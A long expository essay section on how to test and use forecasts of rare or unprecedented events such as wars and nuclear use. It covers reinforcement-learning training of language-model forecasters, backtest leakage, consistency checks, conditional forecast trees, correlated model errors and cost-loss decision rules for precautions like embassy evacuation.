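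To test the first number, analysts need cases in which nobody acted, perhaps because the warning came too late or the government didn't believe it. These cases may be unrepresentative, because a government tends to ignore warnings that its own intelligence contradicts. If that intelligence is at all accurate, attacks will be rarer in the ignored cases than in the others. A government with a fixed rule allows a better comparison. If it acts only on forecasts of 10% or more, and always acts on those, situations rated 9% and 11% should be nearly alike except for the action, so a difference in their outcomes mostly reflects the action. If acting cuts the risk by three-quarters, detecting that difference takes about 170 cases on each side of the threshold. That might be practical for attacks on embassies or shipping, but not for wars.

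Evidence about the threat itself, such as arrests, captured plans or archives opened decades later, can also sometimes show that a plot existed and how far it had got. This can distinguish a prevented attack from an imaginary one, though it doesn't show whether the chance of success was 5% or 20%. Warnings are easiest to judge when they fail to prevent the event. Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the American warnings right, but if the warnings had persuaded Russia not to invade, many people would have concluded that the threat was never real.

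### Training on resolved questions

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on forecasting questions that have resolved. The model gives a probability, receives a reward based on its score, and is adjusted to make better-rewarded answers more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025). According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the developers of a much larger forecasting model also used about 10,000 questions.

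If 300 of those questions concern events with a 1% chance, about three of the events will happen, and there is a 5% chance that none will. On the other 297 or so, the model scores slightly better the closer its forecast is to zero. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. Only the three or so events that happen can train the model not to go lower. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because on a second pass the model has already been trained on the answers, so Turtel and colleagues used each question only once.

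Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, made this much worse. It has the model answer each question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the model answers 1% and 3% to a question whose true probability is 3%. If nothing happens, the 1% answer is better by 0.0008 Brier points, and if the event happens, it is worse by 0.0392. The second difference is rare but so much larger that, on average, it correctly pushes the model toward 3%. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so GRPO pushes the model toward 1% on 97 questions out of 100 and toward 3% on only three, with equal force each time.

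Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the training method GRPO in a simulation with 20 kinds of event whose true probabilities they knew. The model could give any probability from 1% to 99%, but it learned to answer 1% for every kind of event with a probability below 50% and 99% for every kind above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both versions picked the more likely outcome equally often, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. They found the same pattern when they trained a real language model to predict the results of gene experiments.

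The model trained by Turtel and colleagues showed this fault on real questions. Asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it called the chance "almost zero" and answered exactly 0. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, 7.9% were, which might be too few. *AlphaBet* (2026) also leaves out the division, and shows that the division can distort forecasts in other ways, such as flattening them. A user who wants to rely on a trained system's small probabilities should ask whether its developer left out the division.

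Removing the division corrects the bias, but the model still sees very few rare events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests training on market prices when similar cases are scarce. If the true probability is 3%, a market price of 5% is much closer to it than a single outcome, which is always 0 or 1. With thousands of similar cases, the average outcome becomes more accurate than the prices, because the market's errors don't average out. Prices are therefore the better training target for rare events, but a model trained only on prices will struggle to do better than the market, and it learns nothing about dangers that no market covers. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), models of three sizes trained on prices from 512 large markets all stopped improving at about the same level,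 which the study attributes to the limited information in the news summaries they received.

Training data also tends to come from a short period, because a model may remember the outcomes of older events. To avoid this, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses only market questions that resolve after the model has answered them. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained during an economic boom may do badly in a recession. Similarly, a model trained over several months without a major war gets a slightly better reward each time it lowers its estimated probability of one. Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 automatically generated questions to their 10,000, which made their system somewhat more accurate. But questions about the same months share the same few crises, so they add much less information about wars than the same number of independent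 questions would.

Skills learned on ordinary questions may carry over to rare events, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do. Developers could add a penalty for poor calibration on extreme outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested such a penalty on forecasts of British wind speeds. After ordinary training, none of the three kinds of model tested was calibrated for extreme winds, including the more flexible ones. The penalty made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened the forecasts overall. A developer whose system competes on its average score has little reason to accept that trade-off, and for wars there are too few extreme cases to calculate such a penalty.

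## Substitute tests when the event itself gives no feedback

Researchers can't wait for enough nuclear attacks to learn whether a forecaster understates the risk, so they use substitute tests. They ask forecasters about past crises, check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent, score forecasts of smaller events that tend to precede the larger one, or look at whether other forecasters agree. These tests can expose bad forecasters, but none of them shows directly whether a 1% forecast should have been 3%.

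### Backtests on past crises

In a backtest, which withholds later information, a machine forecaster could work through hundreds of past crises in a day, including those that never escalated. The main danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster anyway.

Sometimes the choice of questions gives the answer away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backtest run in 2025 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be "no". When a question asks whether a war or coup will happen before a deadline, an early answer must be "yes". For example, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can only have resolved by 2024 if the war happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in one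 earlier benchmark had resolved early in this way. At that rate, a set of 500 questions about rare events would include 19 of them, possibly outnumbering all the other questions where the event happened. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed.

Leakage through search is harder to prevent. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer, compared with 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Older questions leak more because website owners have had longer to update the pages.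 About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Some search results leak an outcome without stating it. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no. Such leaks matter for rare events because most of these events don't happen, and a forecaster could get credit for a low probability that came from a leak nobody noticed.

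To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that didn't leak the answer and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked it. That difference is about eight times the lead that superforecasters held over the best AI systems in January 2026. The researchers chose only questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so an average backtest would exaggerate accuracy by less.

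Better filters help, but *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 search results still contained later facts after filtering. If such results turn up at random, a forecaster that reads 50 filtered results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one, though the later fact may be irrelevant to the question. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web saved before the event, but a modern search engine may still rank those pages using what people learned later. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

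### Asking a model to forget

Clean search results don't help if the model learned the outcome in training, so some researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 Metaculus questions and telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any model's training ended, and the rest after every model's training had ended.

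The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the old questions and the new ones. If it had fully worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, as human forecasters had (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243). It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get so much coverage. This kind of backtest is therefore less reliable for political and geopolitical questions than for business ones.

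The clearest evidence comes from questions that resolved in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136 on them. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, did worse, at 0.204. On questions whose answers were in neither model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from memorized answers.

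Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Reasoning models didn't mention later events in 98.8% of their written explanations, yet their gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067 Brier points). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes software that dates each factual claim in an explanation and makes the model rewrite the answer if a claim is too recent. That should remove leaks stated in the explanation, but a model can still lower its probability because of a fact it leaves out.

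The safest backtest uses only events from after the model's release. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o had information about a meeting held several weeks after that date. Using only events after release leaves few rare ones to test. If a model came out nine months ago and each of 50 countries has a 1% chance of a coup per year, we would expect about 0.4 coups since then. Researchers can avoid this problem with statistical conflict models by retraining them on data that stops at any date they like, as Mueller and Rauh did.

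A backtest for unprecedented events can only use past events that were unprecedented at the time, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Every current language model was trained on text that describes that collapse. A fair test would also need to include unprecedented disasters that people feared but that never happened, and nobody has a full list of those.

### Consistency checks

Consistency checks need no outcomes at all. Researchers ask a forecaster several related questions and see whether the answers obey the laws of probability.

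| Questions | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a strike has a 2% chance, no strike must have 98% |
| Nested time windows | P(A by March) ≤ P(A by June) | The chance of a strike can't fall when the deadline is later |
| Conditional pairs | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 20% chance of mobilisation and a 10% chance of a strike after it make 2% for both |

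Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that state A will strike state B by the end of March, and 2% that it will do so by the end of June. Every strike by March is also a strike by June, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. A trader could profit from the mistake with contracts that pay $100 if the strike happens by the deadline. At the forecaster's prices, the trader sells the March contract for $3 and buys the June contract for $2. If A strikes by the end of March, the two payouts cancel, and if A doesn't strike by the end of June, neither contract pays. In both cases the trader keeps the $1 difference. If A strikes between April and June, the trader also receives $100.

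Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Because the profit doesn't depend on the outcome, the method works for events decades away. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies it to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. The researchers tested models available in 2024 against ten consistency rules, and counted a failure when the violation was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 41% of those on conditional pairs, and 27% of those where one event implied another.

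The researchers also tested whether inconsistent forecasters were less accurate. For conditional pairs, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so on the news questions the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate. The study covered only a few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a consistency rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate.

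Newer systems can still give contradictory forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the web. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The forecaster's average squared error on that total was 0.047, as large as if the total were always 122% or 78%. Yet *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 followed this rule almost perfectly. Separate searches may explain part of the difference, since searches for "A strikes" and "A doesn't strike" can find different articles.

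The contradictions can be useful if someone investigates their cause. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and correct them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the contradictions by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model given the same task removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Consistent forecasts are therefore easy to produce, but the gain in accuracy comes from finding out which forecast was wrong.

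Consistency checks can also expose a bad recalibration formula before any event happens. Suppose a system's raw forecast gives a 2% chance of a strike in each of the next 12 months, provided none has happened by the start of that month. This implies a 21.5% chance for the year. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, as the AIA Forecaster does, lowers the monthly forecast to 0.12% and the yearly one to 9.6%. But twelve months at 0.12% imply only a 1.4% chance for the year, so the recalibrated yearly forecast is almost seven times too high to be consistent with the monthly ones.

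Standard checks are too lenient for small probabilities, though. A forecaster who gives a strike a 1% chance and no strike a 97% chance implies that the chance of a strike is both 1% and 3%. By the measure that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use, this inconsistency is only about half the size that counts as a failure. Tests of small probabilities should also compare the ratio between the two estimates.

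A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Someone who is convinced that deterrence never fails could give nuclear use a 0.001% chance this year and 0.01% over ten years without failing a check. The checks show only whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together, so a failure is more informative than a pass. If half of all forecasters are good, and 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones pass a check, then a pass raises the chance that a forecaster is good from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

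The checks work as well for unprecedented events as for common ones. For example, Laplace's rule gave India and Pakistan a higher risk of nuclear use than the whole world, which is impossible because the world includes both countries.

### Early indicators and conditional forecasts

Many rare events have more common precursors. Before an invasion, a state usually moves troops, sets up field hospitals and calls up reserves. Forecasts of these steps resolve sooner and more often than forecasts of the invasion.

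The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to choose such steps. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw up simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to a nearer question is evidence about a distant one. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The institute published this question with the four nearer ones that had proved most informative. Visitors can forecast each of the four, and then estimate how likely the disaster would be if the nearer event happened and if it didn't.

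A government could do the same for an invasion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that state A will call up its reserves this year. The forecaster also gives a 20% chance of an invasion within five years if A calls them up, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall invasion forecast is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%. A year later, the 10% forecast has resolved and the invasion forecast should have moved to about 20% or 1%. If A has called up its reserves and the forecaster now says 4%, the forecaster should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a peace offer in the meantime, but a forecaster who often fails to update as the conditional forecasts implied probably didn't mean those forecasts.

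The 20% can't be tested until A has called up its reserves many times. Most links in a longer chain have this problem, and their errors multiply. The table shows a chain of three invented forecasts and what the true probability would be if every forecast were wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction.

| Step | Forecast | True value if every forecast is too low | True value if every forecast is too high |
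|---|---|---|---|
| A mobilises this year | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| A attacks B, if it mobilises | 25% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon, if A attacks | 4% | 6% | 2.7% |
| **All three** | **0.20%** | **0.68%** | **0.06%** |

The true probability could be 3.4 times higher or lower than the forecast, so the highest possible value is more than 11 times the lowest. If the three errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the typical error for the whole chain would be about a factor of two. But the errors are probably related, because a forecaster who wrongly thinks A's president is bluffing will underestimate the chances of both mobilisation and attack.

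Mobilisations happen often enough for analysts to check the first forecast. Getting that forecast exactly right would reduce the range from elevenfold to fivefold. No early indicator would improve the 4% estimate, because nuclear-armed states have never fought the kind of war it describes. Skill at forecasting mobilisations may not carry over to forecasting attacks, because mobilisation shows up in satellite pictures and news reports, while an attack depends on a decision inside one government. AI forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

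The chain also covers only one route to nuclear use. An excellent record of forecasting troop movements is no evidence that a forecaster can predict accidental launches, which may have no warning signs.

### Agreement between forecasters

When no outcome is available, researchers can use reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. This might work because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to settle on.

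*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on questions that did resolve. The researchers randomly assigned people to scoring methods. People scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range questions and for judging explanations and risk-reduction ideas.

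The result shows that people still make an effort when nobody checks their forecasts against events, but not that the method works when all the forecasters share a mistake. It comes from ordinary questions, where forecasters could learn from past outcomes what a sensible answer looks like, and they can't do that for a nuclear attack. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, 1% gets the best score, whatever the real risk is.

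Reciprocal scoring also penalises inside knowledge. Suppose an analyst has learned that an attack is imminent and believes the chance is 90%, while the other forecasters have read only the newspapers and will say 5%. The analyst gets the best score by answering 5%. Other peer-prediction methods try to correct this by rewarding answers that are more common than people expected, so that a well-informed minority can outscore the majority, but these methods work only if several people have the inside information.

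Machine forecasters agree for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and on a given question they read many of the same articles. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, which the models answered without search, and found that the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

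The error correlation of 0.77 in this unreviewed study overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently picked each probability at random between 0% and 60%, and 30% of the events happened, their forecasts would be unrelated but their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.88. The models' shared overestimation is better evidence of a common fault, though these are older models.

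*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Two models made the same mistake more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, and also if both were more accurate. Multiple-choice questions are not forecasts, but if more accurate models also share more of their errors in forecasting, agreement between the best systems will become weaker evidence that a forecast is right as those systems improve.

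Combining forecasts helps much less when the forecasters share errors. By the formula for related questions about one crisis, five forecasters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.2 if the correlation is 0.77. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combination of many models' Covid-19 forecasts beat a simple baseline by 34%, while unbiased models with unrelated errors would have beaten it by 97%.

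A group that includes people may not be much more independent if those people consult language models first. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from their general movement toward the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and people now use these models far more than they did then.

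Disagreement between systems is more informative than agreement. If one system puts the probability of a coup at 0.5% and another puts it at 5%, at least one is badly wrong, and an analyst can compare their reference classes and sources to find out why.

### Ranking the tests

The order depends on whether the event has precedents. Here 1 marks the test that reveals most.

| Test | Rare events | Unprecedented events | What a good result leaves open |
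|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest without leakage | 1 | 3 | Whether the few events in it are typical |
| Early indicators and conditional forecasts | 2 | 1 | The steps that have never happened |
| Consistency checks | 3 | 2 | Whether all the probabilities are too low or too high together |
| Agreement between forecasters | 4 | 4 | Mistakes that all of them share |

If the model had no access to the outcomes, a backtest is the best substitute test for coups because it is the only one that compares forecasts of coups with actual coups. A language model's score on famous crises from before its training ended ranks last, below agreement, because a poor forecaster can score very well if the outcomes were in its training data.

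For a nuclear attack, early indicators are the best substitute test because at least some forecasts of the steps leading to an attack can be checked against what happens. Consistency checks are a close second and take much less work. A ministry choosing between systems could run them in an afternoon, reject any system that gives a strike a higher chance by March than by June, and spend the following year scoring the others on their forecasts of troop movements, broken talks and recalled ambassadors.

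## Deciding on a probability that cannot be checked

A government can run all of these tests and still not know whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 3%, but it has to decide whether to evacuate its embassy. How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the evacuation would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a rule for such decisions that goes back to the early twentieth century. Suppose an event with probability p would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would prevent all of it. Acting costs C whether or not the event occurs, and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L. The loss can include human suffering, as Palmer and Richardson (2014) point out in *Decisions, decisions…!*, but somebody has to quantify it.

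If C is 2 and L is 100, the threshold is 2%, so a government should accept the risk at 1% and act at 3%. Confusing those two probabilities does little harm. A government that does nothing because it believes the risk is 1%, when it is really 3%, loses 3 on average instead of 2. Larger errors are much less symmetrical, because acting on a false alarm never wastes more than 2, while ignoring a true risk of 20% adds 18 to the average loss.

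Thresholds this low are common. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for protecting orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. It also shows that a forecast of a rare event can be valuable despite a poor score. Heavy rain had a base rate of 2%, and European forecasts of it five days ahead scored only 0.06 on a version of the Brier score where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect. Yet users with thresholds near 2% could get roughly 60% of the savings possible from perfect forecasts.

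Weather forecasters can calculate these savings and recalibrate their probabilities because they see the outcomes. If the forecasts are worse than useless, Palmer and Richardson recommend falling back on the base rate: always taking the precaution if the base rate is above C/L, and never taking it otherwise. A government worried about nuclear use has no record for correcting the forecasts and no agreed base rate to fall back on.

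Few precautions in a crisis prevent the whole loss. If the government pays 2 for a measure that prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%. But the threshold stays at 2% if the measure falls short only because some people ignore the warning, since they don't pay for the precaution either. People who ignore advice to leave a country, for example, don't buy a flight. *The boy who cried wolf* (Roulston and Smith) considers a warning that people follow with probability q. The expected cost is then qC + (1 − q)pL, which is less than pL whenever p exceeds C/L.

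A precaution can also change the probability of the event. A visible mobilisation may deter an adversary, or convince it that war is coming and that it should strike first. If the precaution multiplies the probability by m and leaves a share s of the loss, it is worth taking when p is greater than C/(L × (1 − ms)).

| Precaution costing 2 against a loss of 100 | Worth taking above |
|---|---|
| Prevents the whole loss | 2% |
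| Prevents half the loss | 4% |
| Prevents half the loss and makes an attack half as likely | 2.7% |
| Prevents half the loss and makes an attack one and a half times as likely | 8% |
| Prevents half the loss and makes an attack twice as likely | never |

When a government is deciding whether to mobilise, the effect on the other side can matter more than whether the starting probability of an attack is 1% or 3%. A forecaster who gives only that probability leaves out the effect of mobilising.

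### Discounting an untested forecast

Suppose a machine forecaster gives a 20% chance that state A will attack state B within a month, and the base rate is 1%. Someone who doesn't fully trust the forecast can pull it toward the base rate. A convenient way is to average the log-odds. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) recommends this method for combining the forecasts of a crowd. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 1% are −4.60. With equal weights the average is −2.99, or about 4.8%. Giving the forecast three-quarters of the weight produces 10.1%, and giving it a quarter produces 2.2%.

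In effect, this discounts the forecaster's evidence. Going from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25. With equal weights, the same evidence multiplies them by only about 5, the square root of 25. That suits a forecaster who notices real warning signs but habitually exaggerates them. If the forecast is instead equally likely to be sound or worthless, the right calculation is an ordinary average of 1% and 20%, which gives 10.5%. Ord and colleagues use the same method for arguments that may be flawed.

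The weight given to a forecast should depend on the forecaster's record on similar questions. An analyst could collect cases in which the forecaster gave about 20% and the base rate was about 1%. If a fifth of those events happened, the forecast should get full weight. If about one in twenty did, the forecast and the base rate should get equal weight. Telling these rates apart takes only about 30 independent cases, far fewer than telling 1% from 3%. Collecting that many is practical for coups. For attacks between states, the analyst may have only a leak-free backtest and a record on troop movements, so the weight becomes a matter of judgement. The exact weight may still not affect the decision. If the threshold for acting is 2%, any weight on the forecast above about 22% justifies acting, while a threshold of 8% requires a weight of about 67%.

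No single discount suits every forecaster. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found national security officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, which is a reason to discount their warnings. But *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) cites research by Mandel and Barnes in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and became more accurate when the researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%. Discounting those forecasts would have made them less accurate. Machine forecasters vary too, because only some developers have already made this adjustment to the probabilities.

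Discounting is most dangerous when the forecast rests on new information. Suppose the system gave 20% because satellite pictures show A setting up field hospitals near the border. The 1% base rate comes mostly from months without field hospitals, so averaging the two throws away the main reason for concern. Months in which a state made similar preparations are a better comparison. If an attack followed in 15% of them, equal weights give about 17%. An analyst should therefore check the evidence before discounting the number. If the pictures are genuine, the only remaining doubt is whether the forecaster interpreted them correctly. If the 20% rests on one unconfirmed report, a heavy discount makes sense until somebody confirms it.

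### Ranges and robust choice

Some people would rather not give a single number. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues trace doubts about giving probabilities to unique events back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, but point out that policy depends on beliefs about how likely such events are anyway. A range is a natural compromise. If an analyst thinks the chance of an attack is between 1% and 20%, that is enough to justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.5% and to reject one with a threshold of 30%.

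When the threshold falls inside the range, the government needs another rule. It could assume the highest probability in the range, but then the most alarming estimate determines the decision. It could instead minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between an action's expected loss and that of the best action at the same probability. It could also average over the range, but that produces a single probability, which it was trying to avoid.

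Robust choice instead means comparing the available actions to find one that does reasonably well under many different assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested the idea on a simulated lake, where adding pollution brings benefits until the lake reaches an unknown tipping point, after which the damage may be irreversible. They compared maximising expected benefit, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robust choice: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, aiming for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. If a government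 considers only "evacuate" and "stay", for example, there is no compromise option for it to choose.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) turns the approach into a general method, in which analysts use computers to test each strategy against a very large number of possible futures. Lempert argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. RAND, the research institute where he works, has proposed that US national security agencies focus on supporting decisions rather than on forecasting. For climate policy, *Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012) favours robust methods because studies rarely agree on the probabilities that a standard cost-benefit analysis needs.

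These methods reduce the need for exact probabilities but don't remove it, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. An analyst who includes a surprise attack and leaves out an invasion from space has made a rough judgement of probability. Adding increasingly extreme futures can make every affordable strategy look inadequate.

### One crisis, several methods

Suppose a government has staff and citizens in B's capital and would lose 100 in an attack. Evacuating everyone now would cost 8 and prevent the whole loss, so the threshold for evacuating is an 8% chance of attack. The machine forecaster puts the chance of an attack this month at 20%, and the base rate is 1%.

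The government could also pay 1 to keep aircraft on standby and evacuate only if A calls up its reserves. Assume that A would do so in time for an evacuation before 80% of attacks, and that it also does so in 10% of months without an attack. The expected cost of standby is then:

1 + p × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 + 25.6p

| Option | Expected cost if p is 1% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 20% |
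|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| Standby | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Evacuate now | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The choice of method matters a great deal if standby is not available, and very little if it is.

| Method | Choice between staying and evacuating | Choice if standby is available |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the forecast of 20% | evacuate | standby |
| Average it with the base rate (10.5%) | evacuate | standby |
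| Average the log-odds (4.8%) | stay | standby |
| Use the base rate of 1% | stay | stay |
| Assume the highest probability in a range of 1–20% | evacuate | standby |
| Minimise the greatest regret over that range | evacuate | standby |

Standby is the cheapest option if the probability is between about 2.4% and 24%, so the government doesn't need to decide whether 4.8% or 20% is more accurate. Its maximum regret over the range considered is 1.1, compared with 7 for evacuating now and 13.1 for staying.

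If the government starts from 4.8%, waiting is valuable because a call-up would change its decision. A call-up would raise the probability of an attack to about 29%, well above the threshold, and no call-up would lower it to 1.1%. If the government starts from 1%, a call-up would raise the probability only to 7.5%. The government still wouldn't evacuate, so it would have no reason to pay for standby.

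The result depends heavily on how often the warning arrives in time. If A calls up its reserves early enough before only 30% of attacks, standby is the best option only when the probability of attack is between about 6% and 9%. The methods then disagree again, because the 20% forecast favours immediate evacuation and the 4.8% estimate favours staying. A short-notice air strike may need no call-up. Past crises can give some idea of how often a warning comes in time, so the 80% assumption is easier to check than the probability of the attack itself.

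Standby is also attractive because the government can cancel it by sending the aircraft home, whereas it can't undo a pre-emptive strike. But a step that is easy to cancel may still have permanent effects. Withdrawing an embassy for a month could persuade A that nobody will defend B, and sending the diplomats back wouldn't help if A had already attacked.

### Taleb's objection

All these calculations set the loss at 100, as if every attack did the same damage. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks yes/no forecasts are a poor guide to action because they leave out the size of the loss. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise while betting that it would fall. His bet was consistent with his prediction because the market was likely to rise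 but had a small chance of falling a very long way.

The same can happen with wars. Suppose new weapons cut the chance of war between two states from 4% to 2% a year. Each war would have killed 50,000 people before, but now one in twenty would kill 10 million and the rest would still kill 50,000. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to about 11,000, even though a forecaster would be correct to report that the risk of war has halved.

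In Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, the argument takes a more general form. If P_K is the probability that a loss exceeds K, the expected loss from events above K is:

G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with x running from K to infinity

The term K × P_K counts only a loss of K for every such event. The integral adds the damage above K, which can be much larger than the first term when losses are heavy-tailed. Under the power law that Clauset fitted to wars between states, wars with more than 100,000 deaths kill about 2.9 million people on average if no war can kill more than 100 million, and about 23 million if the only limit is a world population of 8 billion. The threshold for a precaution against such a war would be about one-eighth as high in the second case, and even a perfect record of forecasting whether wars break out wouldn't show which limit is right.

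Taleb and his co-authors also object that words like "war" don't specify a size, since a war can have 200 casualties or a million. Under Clauset's curve, if the chance of a war with more than 100,000 deaths is 3%, the chance of one with more than 800,000 is 1%. Mistaking 3% for 1% is therefore equivalent to misjudging the size of the war by a factor of eight.

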